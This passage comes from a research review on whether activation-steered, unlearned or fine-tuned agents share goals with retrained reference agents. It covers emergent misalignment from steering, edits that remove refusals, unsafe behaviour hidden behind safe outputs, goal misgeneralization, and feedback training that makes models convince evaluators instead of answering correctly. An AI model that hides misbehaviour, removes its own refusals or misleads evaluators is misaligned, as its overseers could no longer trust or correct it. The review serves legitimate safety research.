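*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, examines what the reward-trained vectors do. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. With a vector at every layer, the Qwen model averaged 42.9 percent, compared with 43.8 percent after full training. The Llama model averaged 25.8 percent, compared with 26.4 percent.

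The two models differ more on individual tests than in these averages. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, the steered Qwen model scored 18.9 percent and the fully trained one 30.0 percent. On the 2025 AIME, the steered model was ahead, with 17.8 percent against 13.3. Each AIME set contains only 30 problems, so chance may explain part of these differences.

The researchers also trained a single vector at Qwen's last layer. This vector alone closed about half of the gap between the original and fully trained models when both sampled tokens according to their probabilities. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, improved the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, more than a third of the 29.5-point improvement from full training.

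An opening word can plausibly lead the model to use a more careful style of solution that it can already produce. Vectors at earlier layers work differently, and the second-to-last one also makes words about procedure and the symbols that begin code comments more likely. In both papers, then, the steered models improved at mathematics partly because they presented their answers differently. These changes in skill and style don't show that the steered models acquired a different goal.

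### Character traits

Researchers often use contrasting examples to compute vectors that change a language model's character. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) studied 50 behaviours this way in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, combined them with 20 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They name fine-tuning as one of their methods but report results only for steering and prompting, so the study doesn't compare a steered model with a retrained one.

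A prompted model is still a usable reference because it has the same weights as the steered model and receives its target as an input. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it displayed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
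| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. This resembles the finding that fixed vectors captured the general look of a new face but missed its details. A simpler explanation is that they steered only one layer and built each vector from five pairs of prompts, which may be too few for a complicated character.

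A steered model and a prompted model can get the same trait score with very different answers. Averaged over all behaviours, the steered model scored 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while the prompted Llama and GPT models scored around 80 and 88. A steered model could match the prompted model's extraversion score by talking like an extravert while ignoring the question. The steered model's averages may include results from steering strengths that were too high to be useful.

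Most of the traits in the study concern style or temperament. Power-seeking and manipulation are closer to goals, but the judge scored the model's single written answers, and a model can write like someone who wants power without acting to get it.

### Steering and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one subject changes its behaviour across many subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful answers unrelated to code. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can reproduce this. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on the same prompts, and added three times that average to each original model's activations at a few layers.

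The table gives the percentage of coherent harmful answers to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering overshot the fine-tuned model in every case. In Qwen2.5-32B, it produced 278 percent of the change that fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers in Gemma and Llama, so this percentage is meaningless for them, and their fine-tuned versions are poor references for misalignment on this test.

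Fine-tuned models also often brought code into harmful answers where it didn't belong, and steered models did so much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.3 for stray code content after fine-tuning and 11.4 under steering. The steered model sometimes answered requests that the fine-tuned model refused. The steering vectors seem to reproduce a general willingness to give harmful answers, but only part of what the model learned about code in fine-tuning.

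The steering strength largely determines how many answers are harmful. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, the steered model gave harmful answers to 0.3 percent of requests at a strength of 1, which adds the average change at its actual size, and to 37.4 percent at a strength of 2.5. At a strength of 5, the rate fell to zero because almost all the text was incoherent. Somewhere between 1 and 2.5, the steered model should give harmful answers about as often as the fine-tuned one. Researchers could therefore match the overall rate by adjusting the strength, so they need to compare which requests each model answers and what it writes.

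### How far unsafe behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how unsafe behaviour spreads, which is harder to match by adjusting a single strength. They fine-tuned models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others. Across many training settings, the two rates followed the approximate relationship

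Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The slope b measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. When only three layers were fine-tuned at a time, b was generally lower for later layers. For spread from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, b was 0.63 when the first three layers were tuned and 0.37 when the last three were.

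For example, suppose unsafe medical advice rises from 50 to 84 percent and unsafe do-it-yourself advice starts at 10 percent. The do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 26 percent with a slope of 0.63 and about 18 percent with a slope of 0.37.

The researchers then steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one layer at a time. They computed the steering vectors from a fine-tuned unsafe model, subtracting its average activations on safe answers from those on unsafe answers to the same medical questions. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and the slope didn't fall consistently towards later layers. Editing at a given depth therefore didn't spread unsafe behaviour in the way that fine-tuning at that depth did.

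This is only moderate evidence of a real difference. The steering slopes were noisy, especially at layers where steering had little effect, and the experiment covered only one model. But the method could help with other comparisons. If an edited and a retrained model give unsafe medical advice equally often but differ on cooking and cybersecurity, a test that covers only medicine would miss the difference.

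The two misalignment studies come closer to testing goals than the work on images and mathematics, but neither tests them directly. StrongREJECT consists of requests for harmful help, so a model that has only become more obedient can score as badly as one with the goal of causing harm. Mukherjee and colleagues asked ordinary questions instead of requesting harmful help, so unsafe advice is harder to explain as obedience. It could still come from a habit of giving bad advice or from imitating a careless adviser.

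A better test would give the edited and fine-tuned models multi-step tasks in which they could reach the harmful outcome only by making an unusual choice or getting around an obstacle. If both models kept reaching that outcome as the obstacle changed, a shared goal would be a more plausible explanation than a shared style. Researchers could also repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment on 49 values with steering instead of fine-tuning, and check whether pushing a model towards one value has the same side effects on the others.

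## Agents that act alike but differ inside

An edited agent and a retrained one may have different goals even if they make the same choices in every test. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, different goals can lead to the same choices.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Different rewards can favour the same choices. This example adapts one from a lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent starts at the left end of a row of four squares, with a goal just beyond the right end. The plain reward is −1 for each move between squares and 100 for entering the goal. A trainer who wants the agent to learn faster might add 3 points for every move to the right between squares, or might use potential shaping, which adds the change in a score Φ to the reward for each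 move. Here Φ is −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the squares from left to right and 0 for the goal, and later rewards count in full.

| | Plain | Bonus for moving right | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right between squares | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Enter the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total, going straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Total, turning back once on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |

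The shaped total is 9 points above the plain total for every route to the goal, so both rewards rank the routes in the same order. The simple bonus changes the order, because an agent can earn a point each time it steps forward and back. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

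Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The value of each action changes from Q(s, a) to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a situation loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. There is also a proof that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change to the reward is guaranteed to keep the best action the same unless the trainer knows more about the environment.

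The agent with the shaped reward and the agent with the plain reward would make the same choices however anyone rearranged the walls. Saying that the first enjoys progress and the second wants only to arrive therefore seems to describe one goal in two ways. This kind of ambiguity doesn't threaten the reference-policy test.

### Rewards that agree only where tested

The bonus for moving right is a more serious problem. If every run ends after five moves, an agent has no time to turn back and still reach the goal, so going straight to the goal is also best under the bonus. With six moves, turning back once earns an extra point. An experimenter who always stops after five moves can't tell an agent that pursues the goal from one that pursues bonuses.

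How many rewards fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact answer. If the agent always acts optimally, anyone can construct a reward that fits by choosing any value Ψ(s) for each situation and then setting the rewards so that

average of [reward + γΨ(next situation)] ≤ Ψ(s),

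with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. For example, a reward could give 1 point for each move that a cheese-seeking agent would make in one particular maze, and nothing for any other move. An agent with this reward would act exactly like the cheese-seeker in that maze. But it would be following a list of moves, and if someone blocked the path, it would keep walking into the wall.

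An agent that chooses with some randomness reveals more about its reward, because its action probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent follows a softened optimal policy with a known β, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. This is a reason to compare the full action probabilities of edited and retrained agents, not just their most probable actions.

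The other change can still matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose a locked door always stops the agent from going up. The reward for passing through the door could be 1,000 or −1,000 without affecting behaviour until someone unlocks it. In general, if an action's results differ between two environments, a reward that fits the behaviour in the first can give that action any average value in the second. This holds only if the reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

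Testing the agents in more environments reduces the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that comes only from how one writes the reward down. In one example, new environments reveal that an agent values two places, x and y. It prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of environments needed to find the reward to within ε grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of situations.

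A few well-chosen changes to a maze's walls are probably more informative than thousands of extra runs in the original layout.

### A hidden skill

Agents that behave alike throughout a broad test can still differ inside in ways that matter later. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained their original model, which had 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They trained a second model with the same architecture on only the English, so it corresponds to the retrained model in unlearning.

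The researchers fine-tuned the original model to reproduce the English-only model's token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The KL divergence fell nearly to zero, so the matched model would pass a strict comparison on text of this kind. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to match the English-only model.

They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the Korean text the original had learned from. Because the speed of learning depends on the learning rate, they tried ten rates and tracked the best result at each step. The matched model regained its Korean much faster than the English-only model and was ahead at every learning rate. The control learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

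The control matters because the matching process used Korean text, which might have helped a model learn the language. Both students had the same text and targets, but only the one with the original's weights learned quickly. It must have inherited something useful that didn't show in its outputs.

A second experiment showed the same pattern with a skill that is easier to define. The original model, now with 300 million parameters, had learned all four arithmetic operations, while the comparison model had learned only addition and subtraction. After matching, the original regained multiplication and division much faster than the comparison model or the control learned them.

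Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when they damage the inherited weights. They began with models in which a standard unlearning method had suppressed the skill, and mixed in random numbers:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random weights.

They then trained each damaged model to recover its earlier outputs. The model relearned the suppressed skill more slowly at larger values of α. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the relevant data. One would expect this if the skill had survived in the old weights.

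Knowing Korean is a skill, not a goal, so these experiments don't directly refute the assumption that agents which act alike share a goal. But an edited agent is much like the matched model, because it inherits all or most of its weights from the original. Whatever made the maze agent seek cheese could survive an edit that sends it elsewhere, and a little further training might bring the old behaviour back.

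The later essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, by the study's first author, speculates that the same may hold for a model that hides unsafe tendencies behind safe outputs. A fresh network trained on those outputs would be more likely to acquire only the safe behaviour. The experiments with Korean and arithmetic make this plausible, but nobody has shown it for goals.

### A behaviour that returned while the edit stayed

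Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a different mismatch between behaviour and internal change. They edited five language models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests. They first found a direction d, of length 1, that separates the models' activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. They then weakened or removed that direction in the weights that write to the model's main stream of activations:

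W′ = W − a × ddᵀW.

With a = 1, those weights can no longer write anything along d. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on 262,144 examples of ordinary questions and answers, about 0.1 percent of which were refusals. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Original, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
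| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 94 |

Fine-tuning removed an average of 69 percent of the edit's effect by the researchers' measure, which compares each fine-tuned model with its original. Comparing the last two columns gives a slightly lower figure of about 61 percent. The edit initially reduced refusals by 84 percentage points, and the difference was 33 points after both versions had the same fine-tuning. SOLAR seems to have recovered completely when compared with its original, but it still refused 17 points less often than its unedited copy did after the same fine-tuning.

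The obvious explanation is that fine-tuning reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the weights wrote along d at each stage:

ρ = (strength after fine-tuning − strength after the edit) / (original strength − strength after the edit).

A full reversal would give ρ = 1. In these five runs, ρ averaged 0.01 and never reached 0.02. The researchers also tested an edit that shortened the models' answers, and a second kind of further training that used reinforcement learning. Over all 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and did not correlate significantly with how much of the original behaviour returned.

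Fine-tuning changed the weights along d about three times as much as along a random direction, but the changes bore little resemblance to what the edit had removed. The models apparently learned to refuse in another way, which the researchers did not trace. They measured only the edited weights and checked only for a direct reversal of the edit, so a more complicated reversal elsewhere in the network remains possible.

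An edit may therefore still be in the weights but no longer have its intended effect. A model that starts refusing harmful requests again may not do so in the same way as before. How much of the original behaviour returns also depends on the training. Reinforcement learning removed only 2 percent of the refusal edit's effect, but this may be due to its different data and settings rather than the training method.

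Glass and colleagues did not include models trained to stop refusing, so it is unclear whether the return of refusals is a weakness of editing. The same examples might restore refusals just as quickly in a retrained model.

### One vector in two models

Two models can also contain nearly the same internal signal and use it differently. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length.

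The researchers collected 300 pieces of reasoning from the fine-tuned model and ran both models on the same text. For each model, they computed

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall.

"Shortly before" meant about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so the models represented something similar there. Adding either vector made the fine-tuned model backtrack more, as measured by how often it wrote words such as "wait", but had no such effect on the original model.

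The vector from the original model doesn't directly make "wait" more likely as the next word, so it seems to represent something more abstract, which fine-tuning connected to backtracking. It is active in much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it doesn't simply turn backtracking on and off. Random noise also made the fine-tuned model write "wait" more often, though the vector had a much larger effect.

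The finding comes from one pair of models, and some other vector might still make the original model backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues had some success steering original models towards reasoning steps with vectors they trained for that purpose. Ward and colleagues used simple averages, which can miss a direction that would work.

The edited and retrained agents behave very differently, so they aren't an example of agents that act alike but differ inside. They show why we can't infer similar behavior from similar internal signals. Even if both agents contain a signal for the target square, one may use it to choose moves while the other ignores it.

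### Whether hidden differences matter

Someone who defines goals by behaviour can accept all these findings and still defend the test. On this view, two agents have the same goal if they would act alike in every possible situation, even if they work differently inside, just as two calculators can do addition by different methods. An internal difference matters only if it eventually changes what an agent does.

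This seems right, though incomplete, and it fits how potential shaping works. It also fits the experiments with Korean, because the hidden difference showed up in behaviour once training resumed. If the possible situations include further training, the matched model and the English-only model don't act alike.

But the condition in the reply is much stronger than any experiment can check. Researchers test a limited number of situations, and averages can hide the rare ones where agents differ. Internal evidence helps predict what agents will do in untested situations. If an edited agent still has a working cheese-seeking mechanism, researchers have a specific reason to look for mazes that might activate it.

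Some people will reject the behavioural view because they think having a goal requires an internal representation of it. For them, an agent that follows an enormous list of moves has no goal, even if the list covers every maze. Comparing behaviour cannot settle that disagreement, but for most practical purposes it may not need settling, because the agent with the list would be as useful or dangerous as one that represents the goal.

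### Comparing how agents learn

Researchers can extend the reference-policy test by giving the edited and retrained agents identical further training. For the maze agent, they could train both to seek cheese again and record how many training steps each needs before it reaches the cheese in, say, 90 percent of mazes. If the edited agent needs far fewer, it has probably kept something from its earlier training.

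An edited agent might relearn cheese-seeking faster than a retrained one only because it is better at finding its way through mazes. Training both agents on a third objective, which neither has pursued before, would help to distinguish this general skill from traces of the old objective. If the edited agent learns the third objective faster too, it is probably more skilled, but if it is faster only at relearning cheese-seeking, it probably retains such traces.

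The best comparison for the edited agent is an agent trained from scratch on the new objective, because a fine-tuned agent also inherits the original's weights and may return to cheese-seeking just as quickly. Researchers could also copy the control used by Lee and colleagues and train a fresh network to imitate the edited agent. If the copy returns to cheese-seeking much more slowly than the edited agent, the difference comes from the inherited weights, not the behaviour the two share.

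With activation steering, researchers should leave the vector on during further training, since the claim concerns the agent with its edit.

Similar learning curves still wouldn't prove that two agents are alike inside. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a mathematical example. One learner receives shaped rewards and starts by estimating every action's value as zero. Another receives the plain rewards and starts with the estimates equal to Φ. In the row of four squares, consider the first move to the right. The first learner receives 2 points and expects nothing more, so its estimate is off by 2. The second receives −1 and moves from a square worth −9 to one worth −6, so its estimate is off by

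−1 + (−6) − (−9) = 2.

One learner has a different reward and the other has different starting beliefs, but they make the same updates throughout training. Under many common ways of choosing actions, nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour.

### Comparing representations

Researchers can also compare the agents' activations. They can't simply match them number by number, because two networks may store the same information in different places. A common solution is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each network groups its inputs. Both networks process the same inputs, and for each network the researcher makes a table K of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. After adjusting each table so that its rows and columns average zero,

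CKA = sum of K₁K₂ / √(sum of K₁² × sum of K₂²),

where each sum runs over all the entries in the tables. CKA is 1 if the networks group the inputs in exactly the same way, even if they store the information in different places.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA to compare unlearned image classifiers with a retrained one. They started with a network trained on 1,000 image categories and tried to remove 100 of them with a range of unlearning methods. Several methods came close to retraining in accuracy, but the internal representations of all the unlearned models were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Some weren't very similar to either, because unlearning had damaged them.

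Kim and colleagues also repeated the unlearning while changing only the last layer. The accuracy and the representations were very similar to those from changing the whole network. The unlearning methods had apparently left most of the network's information about the removed categories in place and changed how the last layer used it.

An unlearned model could be more similar to the original just because it descends from it, while the retrained model started from different random weights, so the comparison with the original is less decisive than it looks. Two models retrained from different seeds would usually have a CKA below 1 with each other, so the spread across seeds is a fairer standard here too than the CKA of 1 with the retrained model that Kim and colleagues treat as ideal.

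The result of the comparison also depends on the inputs used. If the removed categories are chosen at random, similar categories usually remain, and a retrained network may learn many of the same features from them. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the categories most closely related to a second task, such as recognising species of bird, and compared the models on images from that task. The equivalent for an edited maze agent would be to compare its activations with the retrained agent's in mazes where the old and new objectives require different moves.

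CKA can't detect a fixed steering vector at the layer where a researcher adds it. The vector shifts every input's activations by the same amount, and CKA removes that shift when it subtracts the mean activation. CKA between the original and edited agents is therefore exactly 1 at that layer, however strong the vector is, and any effect can show up only at later layers.

A high CKA also doesn't show how each agent uses its representations, as the backtracking vectors illustrate. Researchers can test this by making the same internal change to both agents and comparing their behavior. For example, they could add a vector associated with the target square to the edited agent and to a fine-tuned reference, and see whether both change course in the same way. A network trained from scratch would need its own version of the vector, because its directions may not match the original's.

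## Faults in the retrained reference

Inferring an edited agent's goal from a passed test assumes that the retrained agent has the target goal. Training rewards an agent only for what it does in the training environments, and agents with different goals can earn the same reward.

### Agents that learned a place instead of an object

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, agents trained in mazes with cheese in the top-right corner headed there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with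 twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

All these agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. They did so consistently across random seeds, so training more reference agents wouldn't reveal the fault. A researcher might take the small variation between seeds as a sign of quality.

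Inspecting the reference's internals may not reveal its faults either. The coin agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. When the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its reward estimate was highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The estimates therefore suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, while its behavior suggests that the goal is to run right, and neither matches the intended goal of getting the coin.

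Sometimes the training environments leave the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in much simpler mazes. The reward was consistent with both goals, so whether this counts as an error depends on whether the trainer wanted lines or yellow things.

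The reward can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. If a model retrained this way were the reference for "give correct answers", an edit that made a model more accurate could fail the test.

### When the test favours the wrong edit

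Suppose the target objective is to reach a gem, and the researcher trains the reference in mazes where the gem is always at the bottom left. The reference learns to go to the bottom left. One edit makes the original agent go to that corner whatever the maze contains. Another edit makes the original agent's cheese-tracking channels respond to gems, so the agent goes to the gem wherever it is.

Both edited agents match the reference in mazes like the training ones. If the researcher moves the gem, the first still matches, because both it and the reference ignore the gem. The second, which has the right edit, goes to the gem and no longer matches. Testing more varied mazes normally helps expose a bad edit, but here it makes the right edit look worse.

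The researcher can avoid this by scoring all three agents on the target reward in the mazes with moved gems. The second edited agent would then outscore the reference, which should lead the researcher to doubt the reference before rejecting the edit.

### How many revealing cases training needs

Training with varied positions helps, but the amount needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the coin agent by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept using location as a guide until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

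Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to rule out an agent that pursues the substitute. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute can do as well as possible in all the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, this agent meets that criterion whenever α is no larger than ε.

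If the gem is away from its usual corner in 10 percent of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner can still succeed in the other 90 percent. A researcher who trains the reference to a 90 percent success rate, to match the original agent's skill, could end up with this agent. The required success rate should therefore apply separately to the mazes where the gem is elsewhere.

In the experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal unless enough of the levels were revealing, meaning that they distinguished the intended goal from the substitute. The threshold was about 10 percent of levels in two of the three environments and about 1 percent in the third, a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the substitute goal was to reach the dish.

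Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return.

An agent that heads for the wrong place has high regret on levels where the two goals conflict, so the method keeps choosing those levels. If an agent's regret is at most ε for every possible mix of levels, its return is provably within ε of the best possible return on any new mix of the same levels. This assumes that the trainer can generate levels where the goals conflict and that the reward is correct in them.

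Practical versions of the method fall short of this guarantee. In the environment where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were revealing. The most advanced version, which used a solver to compute the best possible return, worked in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. But when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. Nobody has a solver for most language-model tasks, so the method may be hardest to use for language models, where references are most expensive to train.

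### Old goals after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned reference can keep its old goal even if the new training environments are well chosen. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared fine-tuned agents with agents trained from scratch. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then fine-tuned copies of each on eight further objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

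An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue or diamond-shaped objects much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Across all the fine-tuned agents, features that appeared only in the first goal kept a much higher value than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them. Each agent had only one seed, but the pattern held across many combinations of objects.

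Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed level and then stops. If every feature is equally easy to learn and all values start at zero, each stage adds

(1 − current value of the object)/2

to the object's colour and the same amount to its shape, with the final level set to 1. The table shows the resulting values for three agents whose last training goal was red crosses.

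| Feature | Red crosses only | Blue diamonds first | Red diamonds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three agents value red crosses at 1, so they would perform equally well in training. But the second agent values blue diamonds just as much, because nothing in the second stage lowered that value. The third values red diamonds at 1.25, so it prefers its old goal to the new one. It already valued red, so reaching the new goal required less learning about crosses. The real agents showed this effect too, though their preferences also depended on how easily the network learned each feature.

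In 88 percent of cases, the full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77 percent of cases, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87 percent. An agent's earlier training therefore affects its preferences, but the order of the stages matters mainly when the two goals share a colour or shape.

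Training from scratch removes what earlier training left behind, but it doesn't remove every fault. Agents trained on a single object generally followed its shape more than its colour, so an agent trained to reach the red cross tended to learn to reach crosses. In Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow gem, the agent followed colour instead. A researcher therefore can't assume that either kind of reference has learned the stated goal.

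Brown and Young's model suggests a remedy for fine-tuned references, which is to keep the unrewarded object present during training. In the model, each update then lowers the value of that object's features, and the reduction is larger the more often the agent chooses the object. For the maze agent, the researcher would leave cheese in the mazes while rewarding only the new target, then test the agent in mazes that contain both.

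### Leftovers in language models

Language models can also keep old behaviour that new training seems to have removed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on many subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the harmful answers to the usual test questions almost disappeared. When they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code, 0.41 percent were harmful. That is about ten times the rate without the formatting, but it is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from three models).

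Combining the two kinds of data in one training stage hid much more of the harmful behaviour. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation gave harmful answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the usual questions and 22.3 percent of the time with the code formatting. Mixing old training data into the reference's training to preserve its skills may therefore also preserve the old behaviour, which may appear only in situations that resemble the old data.

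Some traces affect only how the model learns later. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained language models to behave safely, weakened that behaviour with other fine-tuning, and then repeated the safety training. The models became safe faster the second time. The researchers' explanation is that the first round changes both how common a model's safe answers are and what they look like. If the few remaining safe answers still resemble the training examples, repeating those examples has a larger effect. The researchers also found similar patterns with harmful behaviour and with positive or negative sentiment.

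Supplying the goal as an input doesn't fully avoid leftovers either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent that took its goal from the prompt always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But objects that looked like goals influenced it even when they had no use in the task, perhaps because it associated keys with progress in games. This is only weak evidence about agents that learn a goal from rewards.

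### When training order changes the result

A further problem is that there may be no single retrained agent to match. Yu and colleagues studied this in unlearning, first with a linear model whose prediction for an input x is x · θ, where θ is its list of weights. Each training stage chooses the weights that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − previous θ‖²,

where X and y are that stage's inputs and correct answers. The second term keeps the new weights near the old ones. The model has more weights than the data can determine, so the result depends on where the stage started. Training on dataset A and then B gives different weights from training on B and then A.

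Both models then try to forget the same examples by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to increase the error on those examples. After t steps,

difference in weights = (I + M)ᵗ × initial difference, with M = (2η/k)XᵤᵀXᵤ.

Here I is the identity matrix, Xᵤ contains the k inputs to forget, and η is the step size. In a direction where M equals 0.1, the difference grows by 10 percent per step, so a difference of 0.01 becomes about 1.17 after 50 steps.

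Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions grows at least exponentially. Once that difference exceeds 4ε, at most one of the two models can pass by being within ε of a given retrained model, and possibly neither does.

Gradient ascent would eventually fail to match retraining even if each model had its own reference, retrained in the same order as that model but without the forgotten data. The distance between the two references is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. But the theorem doesn't rule out a match after a few steps.

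The researchers therefore looked for early differences in five language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each one in four stages: following instructions, learning facts about invented authors, solving mathematics problems, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three kept their order. They then made the models unlearn the refusals. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy on school-level mathematics problems after one pass of gradient ascent.

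| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +38.7 | −7.9 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.2 | −9.1 | −14.3 | −2.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | +12.1 | +19.3 | +18.7 | +36.2 | 24.1 |
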